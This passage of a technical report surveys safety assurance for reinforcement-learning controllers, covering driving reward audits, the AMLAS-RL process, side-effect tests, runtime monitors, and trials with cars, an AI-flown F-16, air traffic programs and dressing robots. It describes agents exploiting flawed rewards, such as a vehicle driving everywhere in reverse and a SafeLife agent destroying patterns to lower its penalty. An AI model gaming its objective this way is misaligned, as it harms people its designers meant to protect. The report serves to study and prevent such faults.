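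These results don't mean that the trained cars crashed all the time. A successful trip scores highest under all nine reward functions, so a policy that can drive safely gets the most points by doing so. The wrong ranking matters when the safe choice is to stop or not to set out, as in thick fog or on a blocked road. It also matters near the destination. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress. On the damage scale that Knox and colleagues report, it subtracts at most 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The larger loss comes from the crash ending the trip, because the car then gets no points for the remaining metres. On a one-kilometre route, that loss is 500 points at the halfway mark but only about ten points when the car is ten metres from the end.

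Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds, and they summed rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. Other assumptions would change the numbers, but hardly by a factor of thousands. A more serious objection is that a realistic crash penalty can prevent learning, because an untrained policy that crashes on most trips scores best by never moving. Knox and colleagues accepted this and suggested starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training. The published weights would then be a training aid, and the designers would have to write down the real objective separately.

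Knox and colleagues criticised tuning by trial and error because it fits the objective to one algorithm in one simulator. The ACAS X team also changed its costs repeatedly after looking at the results. But Knox and colleagues make an exception for changes that follow from a better understanding of what people want, and many of the ACAS X changes did, such as the higher penalty for reversals that pilots disliked. An assessor can't tell from the final weights alone which kind of tuning produced them, which is a good reason to ask for the record of changes.

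Choosing the quantities in a reward function can be as hard as choosing their weights. If progress is measured as the share of the route covered, a natural choice, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi. They suggested expressing every effect in money, so that designers need no arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If the delivery firm values a minute at 50 cents, the penalty for a fatal collision should be 23.2 million points, not 1,000. The method is less helpful for harms without an agreed price, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late.

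### A later review of driving rewards

Three years later, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same problems. They sorted the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers they reviewed added the terms up, which gives safety no priority over progress. Many gave the same penalty for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Several left out comfort, and none adapted its reward function to the driving context, such as the type of road or the weather. Some rewarded distance or speed even when the car was driving away from its destination.

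Abouelazm and colleagues noted that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines safety in a way that designers could build into a reward function. They recommended a collision penalty that depends on severity and a continuous risk term, such as the time to collision at current speeds, which the European Commission's researchers also tested. Such a term counts as reward shaping under the first check of Knox and colleagues. Time to collision also misses some dangerous situations. A car following 5 metres behind another at the same 90 km/h receives no penalty, because it isn't closing in and its time to collision is infinite, although Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require a gap of about 40 metres. Abouelazm and colleagues also mention the gap to the vehicle ahead as a measure, which would catch this case, but they consider it a less reliable sign of danger.

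They found no comprehensive method for validating a reward function. The eight checks came closest, but people have to apply them by hand and can't go through every situation in which a car might exploit a loophole. They suggested using programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios as a first step towards automatic checks. They favoured the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues for combining the reward terms.

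### Six stages of assurance for a learned controller

Auditing a reward function shows what a policy should do if training works perfectly, but an assessor also needs evidence about the policy that training actually produced. In *What Is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018), Bragg and Habli proposed a structure for this evidence. They argued, according to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, that assurance methods that assume fixed, predictable behaviour are inadequate for systems that adapt. Their high-level safety case, written in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims and evidence as a diagram, relies on safe reconfiguration, a fail-safe state and continuous monitoring, with assurance continuing after release.

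Imrie, Stefanakos and their colleagues at the University of York then developed AMLAS-RL, a step-by-step process for engineers. They adapted it from AMLAS, an existing York method for models that learn from labelled examples. Their example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend little time in eight unsafe zones, and avoid one obstacle. The goal, zones and obstacle are placed at random.

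1. **Safety scoping.** Engineers describe the system and its surroundings and search for hazards. This produces the safety requirements, which the process takes as correct.
2. **Safety requirements for the component.** They translate these into requirements for the learned policy. The York team changed nothing here, because the policy controls the whole vehicle. It did flag the limits on unsafe zones and collisions as conflicting with the goal.
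3. **Data.** A reinforcement learning system generates its own data, so the engineers apply the usual tests of relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness to the simulator. They write plans for training, internal testing and verification. The developers don't get to see the verification plan.
4. **Learning.** The developers choose a reward function and record it in a log, train one or more policies and test them.
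5. **Verification.** An independent team tests the chosen policy, including in situations likely to be dangerous.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the policy within the whole system and log its errors as sequences of actions, since reward hacking may not show in a single step. The York team's example is a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might damage its cargo.

A failure at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. The delivery firm would benefit most from the fourth and fifth stages, because an assessor could see the reward function in the log and an independent team could look for parcels round the corner. But the process does not guarantee that the first stage will produce a requirement about flower beds.

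#### The three requirements and the tests

The York team required the vehicle to reach the goal with energy left in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10 per cent of missions. The reward rises as the vehicle gets closer to the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The verification team tested the vehicle directly. It also estimated an abstract model from 5,000 runs and analysed it with a probabilistic model checker.

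| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 in a mission | at most 10% |
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checker | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The York team accepted that the developers' results met the requirements and passed the vehicle to the verifiers. When the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it did not meet the first two requirements, and the team advised returning to the third stage.

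The developers' test doesn't show that the vehicle meets the requirement to reach the goal in more than 60 per cent of missions. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on their 60.2 per cent is about three points either way. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 per cent would do at least this well in nearly one test series in four. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate above 60 per cent, the developers would have needed about 626 successes instead of 602. If the true rate is 60.2 per cent, they would need around 160,000 trials to show that it exceeds 60. The failure near the obstacle is also inconclusive, because 57.6 per cent of 250 trials is compatible with a true rate of 60 per cent. The developers' collision result is stronger evidence. A vehicle that collided in 10 per cent of missions would very rarely do as well as 7.56 per cent in 1,000 trials, although that percentage can't be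 exact, since it would mean 75.6 collisions.

The average time in unsafe zones is the wrong measure for a limit on each mission because it can hide a few very bad trips, as with the car that passes cyclists. The model checker also calculated an average. To support the requirement, the team would have to count the missions that went over 20 steps. If none did in 1,000 trials, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a thousand do. An average can only show that some missions went over the limit, as it did near the obstacle, where it was 23.48.

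The thresholds also deserve scrutiny, because a delivery firm making a hundred trips a day could have ten collisions a day and still meet the third requirement. The York team chose its figures for a demonstration, but a real firm could follow all six stages just as carefully with a threshold that nobody outside the firm would accept.

#### A reward function with its signs reversed

The preprint's formulas contain two mistakes that would matter a great deal in a real vehicle. It defines the reward as R = r − c, where r is the reward for progress and c is the penalty, but then sets c to −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. Subtracting a negative number increases the reward, so the formula as printed rewards the vehicle for crashing.

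Suppose the goal is 2 metres away and the vehicle earns 1 point per metre of progress. Driving to the goal then earns 2 points. Sitting in an unsafe zone for a whole 500-step training run earns 50, and hitting the obstacle at the end adds 10. The highest-scoring policy would be to stay in the unsafe zone and then crash.

The other slip is in the properties for the model checker. The preprint assigns 2 to a collision and 3 to reaching the goal, but the properties swap these numbers. As printed, they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60 per cent of missions and reach the goal in at most 10 per cent.

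The York team's code probably has the right signs and labels. A vehicle trained on the printed reward is unlikely to have reached the goal in most missions with so few collisions, and the model checker's figures would have failed both printed properties. The printed version is still a clear case of a misspecified objective, because each formula looks reasonable until someone puts numbers into it. Comparing the score of a crash with that of a successful trip, the kind of check Knox and colleagues propose, takes a minute and would reveal the reversed sign. Verification against the printed properties would miss it, since both errors favour crashing and a vehicle that crashed on most missions could pass.

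### Side effects in a grid of living cells

None of the York requirements concerns harm that nobody listed. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests for this kind of harm in a simulated grid based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The system earns 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes, 3 for each cell it grows in a marked place, and 1 for reaching the exit. Green patterns stand in for the flower beds. They have no effect on the reward, and the researchers measure damage to them without telling the system.

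A simulator makes this measurement possible because the researchers can rerun the same level without the system. They record 1,000 states after each run ends and measure how much living material would have to move, appear or vanish to turn one run's average patterns into the other's. A score of 0 means no side effect.

The researchers trained systems with PPO, the standard algorithm that VSRL also builds on. They then added a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, excluding the system and its goals.

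| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove red cells, nothing else moving | 0 | 76% | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 70% | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 53% | 0.10 |
| Find the exit among moving patterns | 0 | 64.0% | 0.62 |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| | 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

In the still world, the penalty reduced damage, but the system also did less work. In the moving world, a small penalty nearly stopped the system from finding the exit and didn't reduce the damage. The system lost points for every natural change in the patterns, whatever it did, and these random losses obscured the reward for the task. When some cells kept creating new patterns at random, a system with a penalty of 0.5 destroyed those patterns to bring the grid closer to its initial state, and damage to them rose from 0.09 to 0.91. Amodei and colleagues had predicted this kind of interference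 in 2016.

A street is much more like the moving world than the still one. Better baselines for such a penalty exist, but Wainwright and Eckersley thought the measures built on them needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Their results come from a simple network without memory that often got stuck in loops, and a stronger system might do better. Still, the results show that an engineer can't assume a penalty that works in a quiet test environment will reduce side effects in a busy one.

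### Does a policy come to depend on its monitor?

Runtime assurance can protect a system while it learns, as VSRL showed with zero violations, but it also changes what the system learns. If a monitor always replaces a dangerous action with the same safe one, the training algorithm gets no sign that the choice was wrong, so VSRL picks its substitutes at random.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, in a team that included the Air Force Research Laboratory, tested how run time monitors affect training and performance in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 policies on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions and docking one in three dimensions. Docking succeeded if the spacecraft came within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The researchers varied the algorithm,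 the type of monitor and how they reported interventions to the algorithm, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. They then tested each finished policy 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it.

The next table gives the share of successful tests for PPO with one type of monitor, a version of the Simplex architecture that predicts where its backup controller would take the system.

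| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that policies "sometimes" become dependent on the monitor, and that chance plays a large part, because policies trained the same way with different random seeds differed. Penalizing each intervention made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out. Policies trained without a monitor and penalized for each violation gave the most reliable results, but this is an option only in a simulator, where violations do no harm. For learning on a real machine, the team recommended a monitor combined with a penalty for interventions.

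They also found that the policy learned more from monitors that step in late and take over completely than from monitors that continually nudge it away from danger. With late intervention, the system encounters a wider range of situations. This suggests a trade-off between the comfort of people near the machine and the quality of what it learns.

When the team tried to replicate published studies with the original code, they found that some had given only the protected systems easier starting conditions, or had tuned only those systems. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the team corrected for this. Assessors should therefore be cautious about any single comparison that favours a safe learning method over an ordinary one.

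Later experiments also found that policies can depend heavily on a safety filter used in training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), policies trained only with the filter did well while it was on and much worse without it. Policies trained with both the filter and a safety term in the reward still reached their goals without the filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tested three simulated agents among four obstacles. After the researchers removed the filter, agents trained with one standard algorithm collided in 98.3 per cent of runs, and agents trained with another in 8.0 per cent. With an added training step that teaches the policy to imitate the filter's corrections, none collided in this setting. But when the researchers put 16 agents into the same kind of world without further training, agents collided in 2 to 13 per cent of runs.

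A policy's dependence on its monitor may not matter if the monitor always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter need not lower the best performance a policy can reach, provided that the same filter stays on in service. The difficulty for certification is that the monitor can fail. Suppose it is out of action for one hour in ten million. If the policy proposes a dangerous action every hour because it has always relied on correction, accidents happen about once in ten million hours. If it proposes one only every thousand hours, accidents are about a thousand times rarer. A firm that wants to count the learned controller as a second line of defence therefore has to test it with the monitor switched off.

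### Rewards for traffic signals and aircraft separation

The checks for driving rewards also work for traffic signal controllers. Suppose a controller loses one point per second for each queuing car. A green light for pedestrians stops all traffic for 20 seconds, so if 15 cars wait during that time, the controller loses 300 points. The reward doesn't include pedestrians, so the highest-scoring policy never lets them cross. The conflict monitor would accept this policy because it checks for conflicting greens, and in a simulation without pedestrians the controller would appear to perform very well. The fifth check, for missing attributes, reveals the fault without a simulation.

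Aircraft under radar control on long routes must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose a program that gives speed and heading instructions loses 1 point whenever two aircraft at the same height come within 5 nautical miles of each other, and 0.001 points for each instruction. It won't act on a conflict if an instruction would reduce the probability of losing that point by less than one in a thousand. And because the penalty applies only once, the program has no further incentive to keep two aircraft from colliding once they are 4.9 nautical miles apart.

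A designer could correct this by subtracting 1 point for every second below 5 miles, but the new reward would score some near collisions above much safer flights. Two aircraft that fly side by side 4.9 miles apart for ten minutes would lose 600 points. Two that meet head-on at 480 knots each and miss by 200 metres would lose only about 38, because they are within 5 miles of each other for about 38 seconds. A penalty that grows steeply as the distance shrinks would put the two cases in the right order, and an assessor can test this by comparing a few such pairs, as Knox and colleagues did with crashes and parked cars.

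### What simulators cannot show

The York researchers wrote that their simulator could capture the vehicle's dynamics and surroundings "perfectly", which is true because the vehicle exists only in the simulator. For a real vehicle, running more trials would not reduce errors in the simulator. If the simulated wheels gripped slightly too well and raised the success rate by two percentage points, 160,000 trials would give a very precise estimate of the wrong rate, and the margin of error would not reflect the mistake because it covers only chance.

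Hamilton and colleagues point out that a crude simulation may also let a vehicle carry on after a crash that would have destroyed it, so the policy learns how to continue afterwards. They ended a run as soon as such a crash occurred. Some driving rewards use the exact damage from a collision, which a simulator can provide but which is extremely hard to measure on a road, as Abouelazm and colleagues note. One of the reward functions audited by Knox and colleagues used information about traffic lights and obstacles that the car doesn't have when it drives.

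A simulation can reveal a side effect only if it models whatever is harmed and someone measures the damage. Wainwright and Eckersley deliberately put green patterns in their grid so that damage to them could be measured. A simulated living room may include a user whose legs never get weaker, and a robot that fetches things for that user would appear to do no harm. People must still decide how much harm is acceptable, even when the simulator is accurate.

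Simulators such as SafeLife can rerun the same conditions without the agent to isolate its effects, which a road test cannot do with a car. Firms also may not crash real cars repeatedly to collect enough data for reliable statistics. The York team plans to repeat its exercise with a physical robot trained in simulation, which would show how far the simulated and physical results differ.

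## Trials on real vehicles, aircraft and robots

A simulated vehicle can crash thousands of times while it learns, but in a trial with a real vehicle someone has to stop a bad run before the crash, so the result depends on the safeguard as well as the policy. Researchers have used human operators who can take over, kept speeds and forces low, and, in air traffic control, kept the new software disconnected from real aircraft.

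### A car that learned to follow a lane

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, describe what they call the first application of deep reinforcement learning to a full-sized autonomous car. They used a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy received one camera's image, the car's speed and its steering angle, and chose a steering command and a target speed. The reward was the car's forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took over, so a policy could collect more reward by driving further before that happened.

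The team first used a simulator to choose settings such as the learning rate. It then started again on the car with random parameters, so the policy itself learned entirely on the road. To make the car explore, the team added noise x to each action:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\theta(\mu-x_t)+\sigma\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here ε is a fresh random number at each step, σ sets the size of the jolts, and θ sets how strongly the noise returns to its average μ. The best values in the simulator were θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. If μ is zero, these give a typical error of about 0.44 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. When adjusting the noise for the real car, the team had to weigh its usefulness against the safety driver's comfort. Large noise takes the car into more situations, but the driver can anticipate small, short-lived noise more easily.

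The automation switched off as soon as the driver touched the brake, throttle or steering wheel, or pressed an emergency button. A run also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 2.8 metres in the second a driver may need to react. At 50 km/h, it would cover nearly 14 metres in that time and have 25 times the kinetic energy. The driver could be an effective safeguard here because the car was slow and the road was private.

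| Policy | Training on the car | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | 11 |
| Learned from camera pictures | 35 runs, 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed pictures | 11 runs, 15 minutes | 0 |

These are the best results for each kind of policy. Kendall and colleagues compressed the images with a second network, which they trained on the car at the same time as the policy.

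The safety driver also affected the objective, because each takeover ended the run and stopped the reward. A driver who let the car wander to the edge of the lane would have taught it that wandering carried no penalty. In the simulator, the team found that ending runs early, the more cautious choice, also gave a better policy. Hamilton and colleagues later got better learning from monitors that intervene late, which suggests that the best time to intervene depends on the task.

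Kendall and colleagues saw a flaw in their reward. A policy trained to avoid takeovers may also avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. The test road had no such turn, so the trial could not show whether this would happen. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the safety driver ended the run and the team deleted it from the training data. This kept the data clean, but the policy learned nothing about traffic.

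### Driving policies on roads and tracks in 2025 and 2026

In a later trial, reported in *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), an untrained policy again began learning on a real vehicle, with a person who took over when necessary. Takeovers were frequent during the first 10,000 steps, while the car's behaviour was close to random, and again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps the car completed its route without help, and it also drove a route it had not trained on.

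The second peak matters more for safety than the final success. A policy that had become fairly reliable on one kind of road needed human takeovers again once the road became crowded, when a late takeover could injure someone. The takeover rate measured how much the policy relied on the person at the controls to prevent harm, and an assessor who saw only the last 1,000 steps would miss this reliance.

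Two studies from autumn 2026 kept exploration off the road. *DriveZero* (2026) trained its policy in simulated scenes that started from recorded drives, with copies of the policy controlling the surrounding vehicles. The researchers used the outputs of real onboard sensors to degrade what the policy could see, so that it would get used to their errors. They then put the policy on a small fleet, and it controlled a car on a crowded urban road. Their account of the road trial refers to a demonstration video but does not give the distance driven, the number of takeovers, or who or what could override the policy. Readers can conclude that the policy works on a real car, but they cannot estimate how often it fails.

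*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) used offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from existing recordings without trying actions itself. The researchers tested the policy on a full-sized truck on a snow-covered test track, where it followed another vehicle, dealt with one that overtook it, and drove round bends. They describe the evidence as qualitative. The closed track was a major safeguard because it kept the public away. But the other vehicles belonged to the trial, and the truck faced only scenarios the researchers had thought of.

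### A fighter jet flown by learned controllers

The US Air Force's X-62A is an F-16 modified so that other software can fly it. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers working for DARPA, the American military's research agency, uploaded programs to the aircraft in early December 2022 and flew them over several days, having tested them in simulated dogfights. The commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School said in an official video, quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), that machine learning had never before controlled the flight path of a fighter. By September 2023 the programme had made 21 test flights, the last of them against an F-16 with a human pilot.

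*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that two pilots sat in the jet's cockpit to monitor the systems and switch between programs, but never had to take over. According to FlightGlobal, a safety pilot is aboard every such flight, including one in May 2024 with the Secretary of the Air Force in the other seat.

The team also increased the risk gradually. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the programs flew defensive manoeuvres first and only later attacked nose to nose. In those attacks, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over one second apart. A pilot could have done very little about a wrong turn at that moment, so safety at close range depended on decisions made before the flight. One was to hold the programs to the training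 rules that human pilots follow, and FLYING reports that they kept to all of them.

These safeguards do not require anyone to understand how the learned programs choose their actions, so the flights could go ahead without the tracing evidence that civil aviation demands. The flights were tests, and permission to test is much narrower than certification. Breaking Defense (2024) reported the commandant as saying that no route to flight certification existed for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

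Learning happened between flights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, about 4,800 per flight on average. The published accounts describe no learning in the air, so each version was probably frozen while it flew. Freezing the software prevents exploration during a flight, but the next flight tests changed software with two people on board.

Twenty-one flights, with pilots on board and software that kept changing, are not enough to support Edwards Air Force Base's description of the dogfights as successful proof that aerospace can use non-deterministic AI safely. The programme's manager made a more modest claim, telling Defense News that the purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents".

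### Trials in air traffic control

An air traffic control program can be tested on data from real flights without controlling them. The best-known attempt is Project Bluebird, run by the British air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Its researchers built a digital twin, a simulation of British airspace that combines recorded and live flight data with a learned model of how aircraft climb and descend. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the twin as a place to explore higher levels of automation safely.

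Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put two programs through an adapted version of the five-month basic course for trainee controllers at NATS. Neither program used reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules the team drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for the best routes with an optimisation algorithm. In the examination, an instructor watches three half-hour simulations that the programs' developers have not seen, grades each skill on a four-point scale and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then decides whether the candidate passes, which requires a satisfactory grade in every skill. The project left out radio communication and human factors, such as how a trainee copes with mistakes.

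An examiner of this kind can find faults that a formula would miss. Trainees learn to direct aircraft so that they would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. This resembles the rule that an action is safe only if it leaves another safe action available. If a program let two aircraft converge, with a turn planned for one of them three minutes later, an instructor would mark it down. A reward that counts only breaches of the separation minimum would be unaffected, because no breach occurs.

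The programs failed their first examinations. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, explains in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that one program could keep up with the instructor in real time only after the team limited how far ahead it planned. With that limit, it struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon attributes this to a lack of processing power and considers the design sound. He may be right, but a test with unlimited computing time would not have revealed the problem.

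NATS also planned a shadow trial for 2026, according to Karp and Iannotta in the magazine *Aerospace America*. A program would receive live data on real flights but give instructions only to the flights' copies in the digital twin, and the researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. Data would leave the operations room through a link with "no way in", as Cannon put it. Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), an article by a researcher on the project, reports no results from such a trial. It describes the project as still building the twin and developing a framework that regulators could use to judge whether such systems meet safety requirements.

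The one-way link would keep the program from endangering passengers, but it also limits what the trial can show. Suppose the program turns an aircraft 10 degrees left and the human controller leaves it on course. At 480 knots, the real aircraft and its copy will be about 7 nautical miles apart after five minutes, which is more than the 5-mile minimum separation. From then on, the researchers can't use live data to check whether the program's plan works, and have to trust the twin's prediction of what the aircraft and its neighbours would have done.

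#### Advice on live traffic

On 21 September 2026 the FAA launched SMART, an AI tool that suggests changes to flight routes and schedules, at three airports around Washington. The tool draws on about 200 sources of data, including weather, traffic flow and staffing. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that staff are supposed to review every suggestion before acting on it, and that the tool is meant to reduce delays rather than improve safety. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, and the head of the company that built SMART said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that "the machine never makes a decision".

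Human review is a weaker safeguard for this tool than for a car drifting out of its lane, because a traffic manager can spot a route through a thunderstorm but cannot recalculate a plan based on 200 sources. If the plan saves delay by filling one sector to its limit, the controller there has to manage the full sector. The controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). People can review a tool better when they know its weaknesses. One British controller recalled in Stuff that colleagues were nervous about an earlier collision-alert system until they had learned the few situations in which it was wrong. Those situations may change if a developer retrains a model.

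Operation Blue Skies, a British trial that starts this winter over the eastern North Atlantic, aims to reduce persistent vapour trails, a side effect that an objective built on fuel and delay would leave out. These trails warm the climate and account for about a third of aviation's climate impact. AI models will predict where they would form, and aircraft will make small changes of altitude on about 20 to 40 test days each winter for two winters, with controllers coordinating the changes through the usual channels, according to the Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off*. The safeguard is therefore the ordinary rules for keeping aircraft apart. Imperial College London will independently assess both the climate benefit and the effects on airlines, according to The National's *Flight path changes aim to cut planes' climate-warming contrails* (2026). Few of the other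 trials in this section have an assessor who did not build the system.

### Traffic signals: few trials on the street

*GuideLight* (2024) stated that nobody had deployed a traffic signal controller based on reinforcement learning in the real world, and that researchers had ignored the requirements for doing so. That claim may be out of date. Traffic signals look like an easy place to try reinforcement learning, since the conflict monitor already prevents conflicting greens. Other adaptive controllers were already in use on real roads by 2024. In Texas, engineers moved software agents from a simulator to real junctions, where they cut average delay by about 40 per cent, according to a 2020 report.

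Despite its title, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a simulation, calibrated with traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida. The method reduced delay by 4.9 to 19.9 per cent compared with signals that respond to detectors in the road.

A street trial could check such a figure. If the average delay on a corridor varies by about 10 per cent from day to day, a city would need about 63 days with each controller to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent improvement. The policy in *GuideLight* chooses only among combinations of movements that do not conflict, so the conflict monitor would rarely have to act. Because the monitor does not respond to queues, engineers would also need a way to return to the old timetable during the trial, and a limit on waiting times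 that the policy could not change.

### Robots that dress people

A robot that puts a sleeve on someone's arm has to touch a person who may move. *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019) describes a flawed reward in simulation, where robots often dressed people very fast because this maximised their reward. The researchers considered such speeds undesirable on a real robot, and they tested what happened when they scaled down the policy's movements without retraining it. Slowing a trained policy is simple, but the slower robot behaves differently from the one that was trained, so it needs its own tests.

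In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a robot-dressing policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The simulated arms stayed still because the software could not reliably model cloth on a moving arm. They then used the policy to dress eight volunteers in 192 trials, recorded images and forces, and improved the policy offline with those recordings. The robot did not try random movements on the volunteers, but they were exposed to the first policy's mistakes.

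The reward for the second stage required a measure of progress, which a simulator can calculate but a camera can't. The team therefore asked a vision-language model, a program that compares pictures with a written goal, which of two pictures better showed the jacket going onto the arm, and collected 4,000 of these comparisons. For another 4,000, they treated the later picture as the better one. Hao and colleagues combined the two sources because, as they acknowledge, the later picture isn't always better when the sleeve gets caught. They also subtracted points for excessive force.

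In the final study, 12 people aged 21 to 39 went through 264 trials with the new policy and two older ones. They moved their arms on purpose, for example to scratch their heads, to imitate disturbances such as tremors. Several safeguards limited the harm:

- The robot stopped if the force exceeded 18 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.8 kg.
- It also stopped when the person asked, or after more than ten steps without progress.
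- Impedance control made the arm give way like a spring. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, for example, a person who pushed it 5 cm aside would feel 10 newtons.

The new policy covered an average of 85 per cent of the arm in its 168 trials. Participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable. The ratings are useful evidence because comfort was not part of the reward, so the policy could not have raised them just by exploiting the reward.

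The force limit also ignores the area over which the force acts. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023), which introduced one of the older methods, defines safety as keeping the garment's force on the body below a threshold, and estimates that force at the robot's hand. A sleeve sliding over the forearm might press on 20 square centimetres and one caught on a thumb on only 2, so the same force would put ten times as much pressure on the thumb. The older method also predicts the force of each movement and rejects those above the limit, assuming that the person keeps still. When Hao and colleagues tested it in simulation with moving arms, it covered 37 per cent of the upper arm, compared with 36 per cent for a policy without force information and 64 per cent for their own. Predictions are of little use when the arm moves unexpectedly, but a stop triggered by the measured force still works.

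### How much a clean result proves

The rule used earlier for test driving, T ≥ 3/λ, also applies here, so a short run without failures rules out only high failure rates. The next table gives the highest failure rate compatible with each result at 95 per cent confidence.

| Trial | Result | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-following car | 250 metres without a takeover | one takeover every 83 metres |
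| X-62A | 21 flights without a takeover | one takeover every 7 flights |
| Dressing robot | 168 trials, if none caused an injury | one injury every 56 trials |

Even these limits are generous. The X-62A's software changed throughout its 21 flights, so they did not all test the same system. The dressing trials involved only 12 people. If the risk depends mainly on the person, for instance on whether their skin is fragile, the trials could have missed an injury that would affect as many as 22 per cent of users. They also did not include the older people who might benefit most from such a robot.

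Longer trials would reduce statistical uncertainty but would not reveal every kind of harm. An 80-second trial of robot-assisted dressing cannot show whether people who get this help every morning lose the ability to dress themselves. Kendall and colleagues tested their car on a private road and did not count damage to anything beside the road.

Small trials are much better at exposing frequent faults than rare ones. Instructors needed only a few half-hour exercises to find that a traffic program planned badly, and a few minutes in the Twizy were enough to compare a learned policy with driving straight ahead. Small trials can also test the safeguard, if it has to act. Kendall's safety driver had to take over repeatedly, which showed that a person can do this at 10 km/h. The X-62A's pilots never took over, which is reassuring about the programs but doesn't show whether the pilots could have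 recovered the aircraft in time. A test team can find that out by making the policy misbehave on purpose at a safe distance and timing the takeover.

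## What recalls, accident investigations and crash statistics show

A fleet in daily service meets situations that a trial of a few hundred runs is likely to miss. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

A car maker that finds a safety defect in the United States has to file a recall report with NHTSA. Waymo owns all its cars, so its recalls mean new software or a restriction on where the cars may go. Recall reports describe dangerous behaviour even when nobody was hurt, which makes them more useful than crash counts for judging whether an objective was well specified. But the company writes them itself, and Waymo left the field for the cause empty in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

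### Waymo's five recalls

The table sorts the recalls by what seems to have gone wrong. "Misspecified objective" means that the car ranked or weighed known considerations badly, "missing requirement" means that its developers had not specified what it should do in that situation, and "perception failure" means that it did not recognise what was in front of it.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Behaviour | Tentative class |
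|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | drove on while a school bus still showed its stop arm | misspecified objective |
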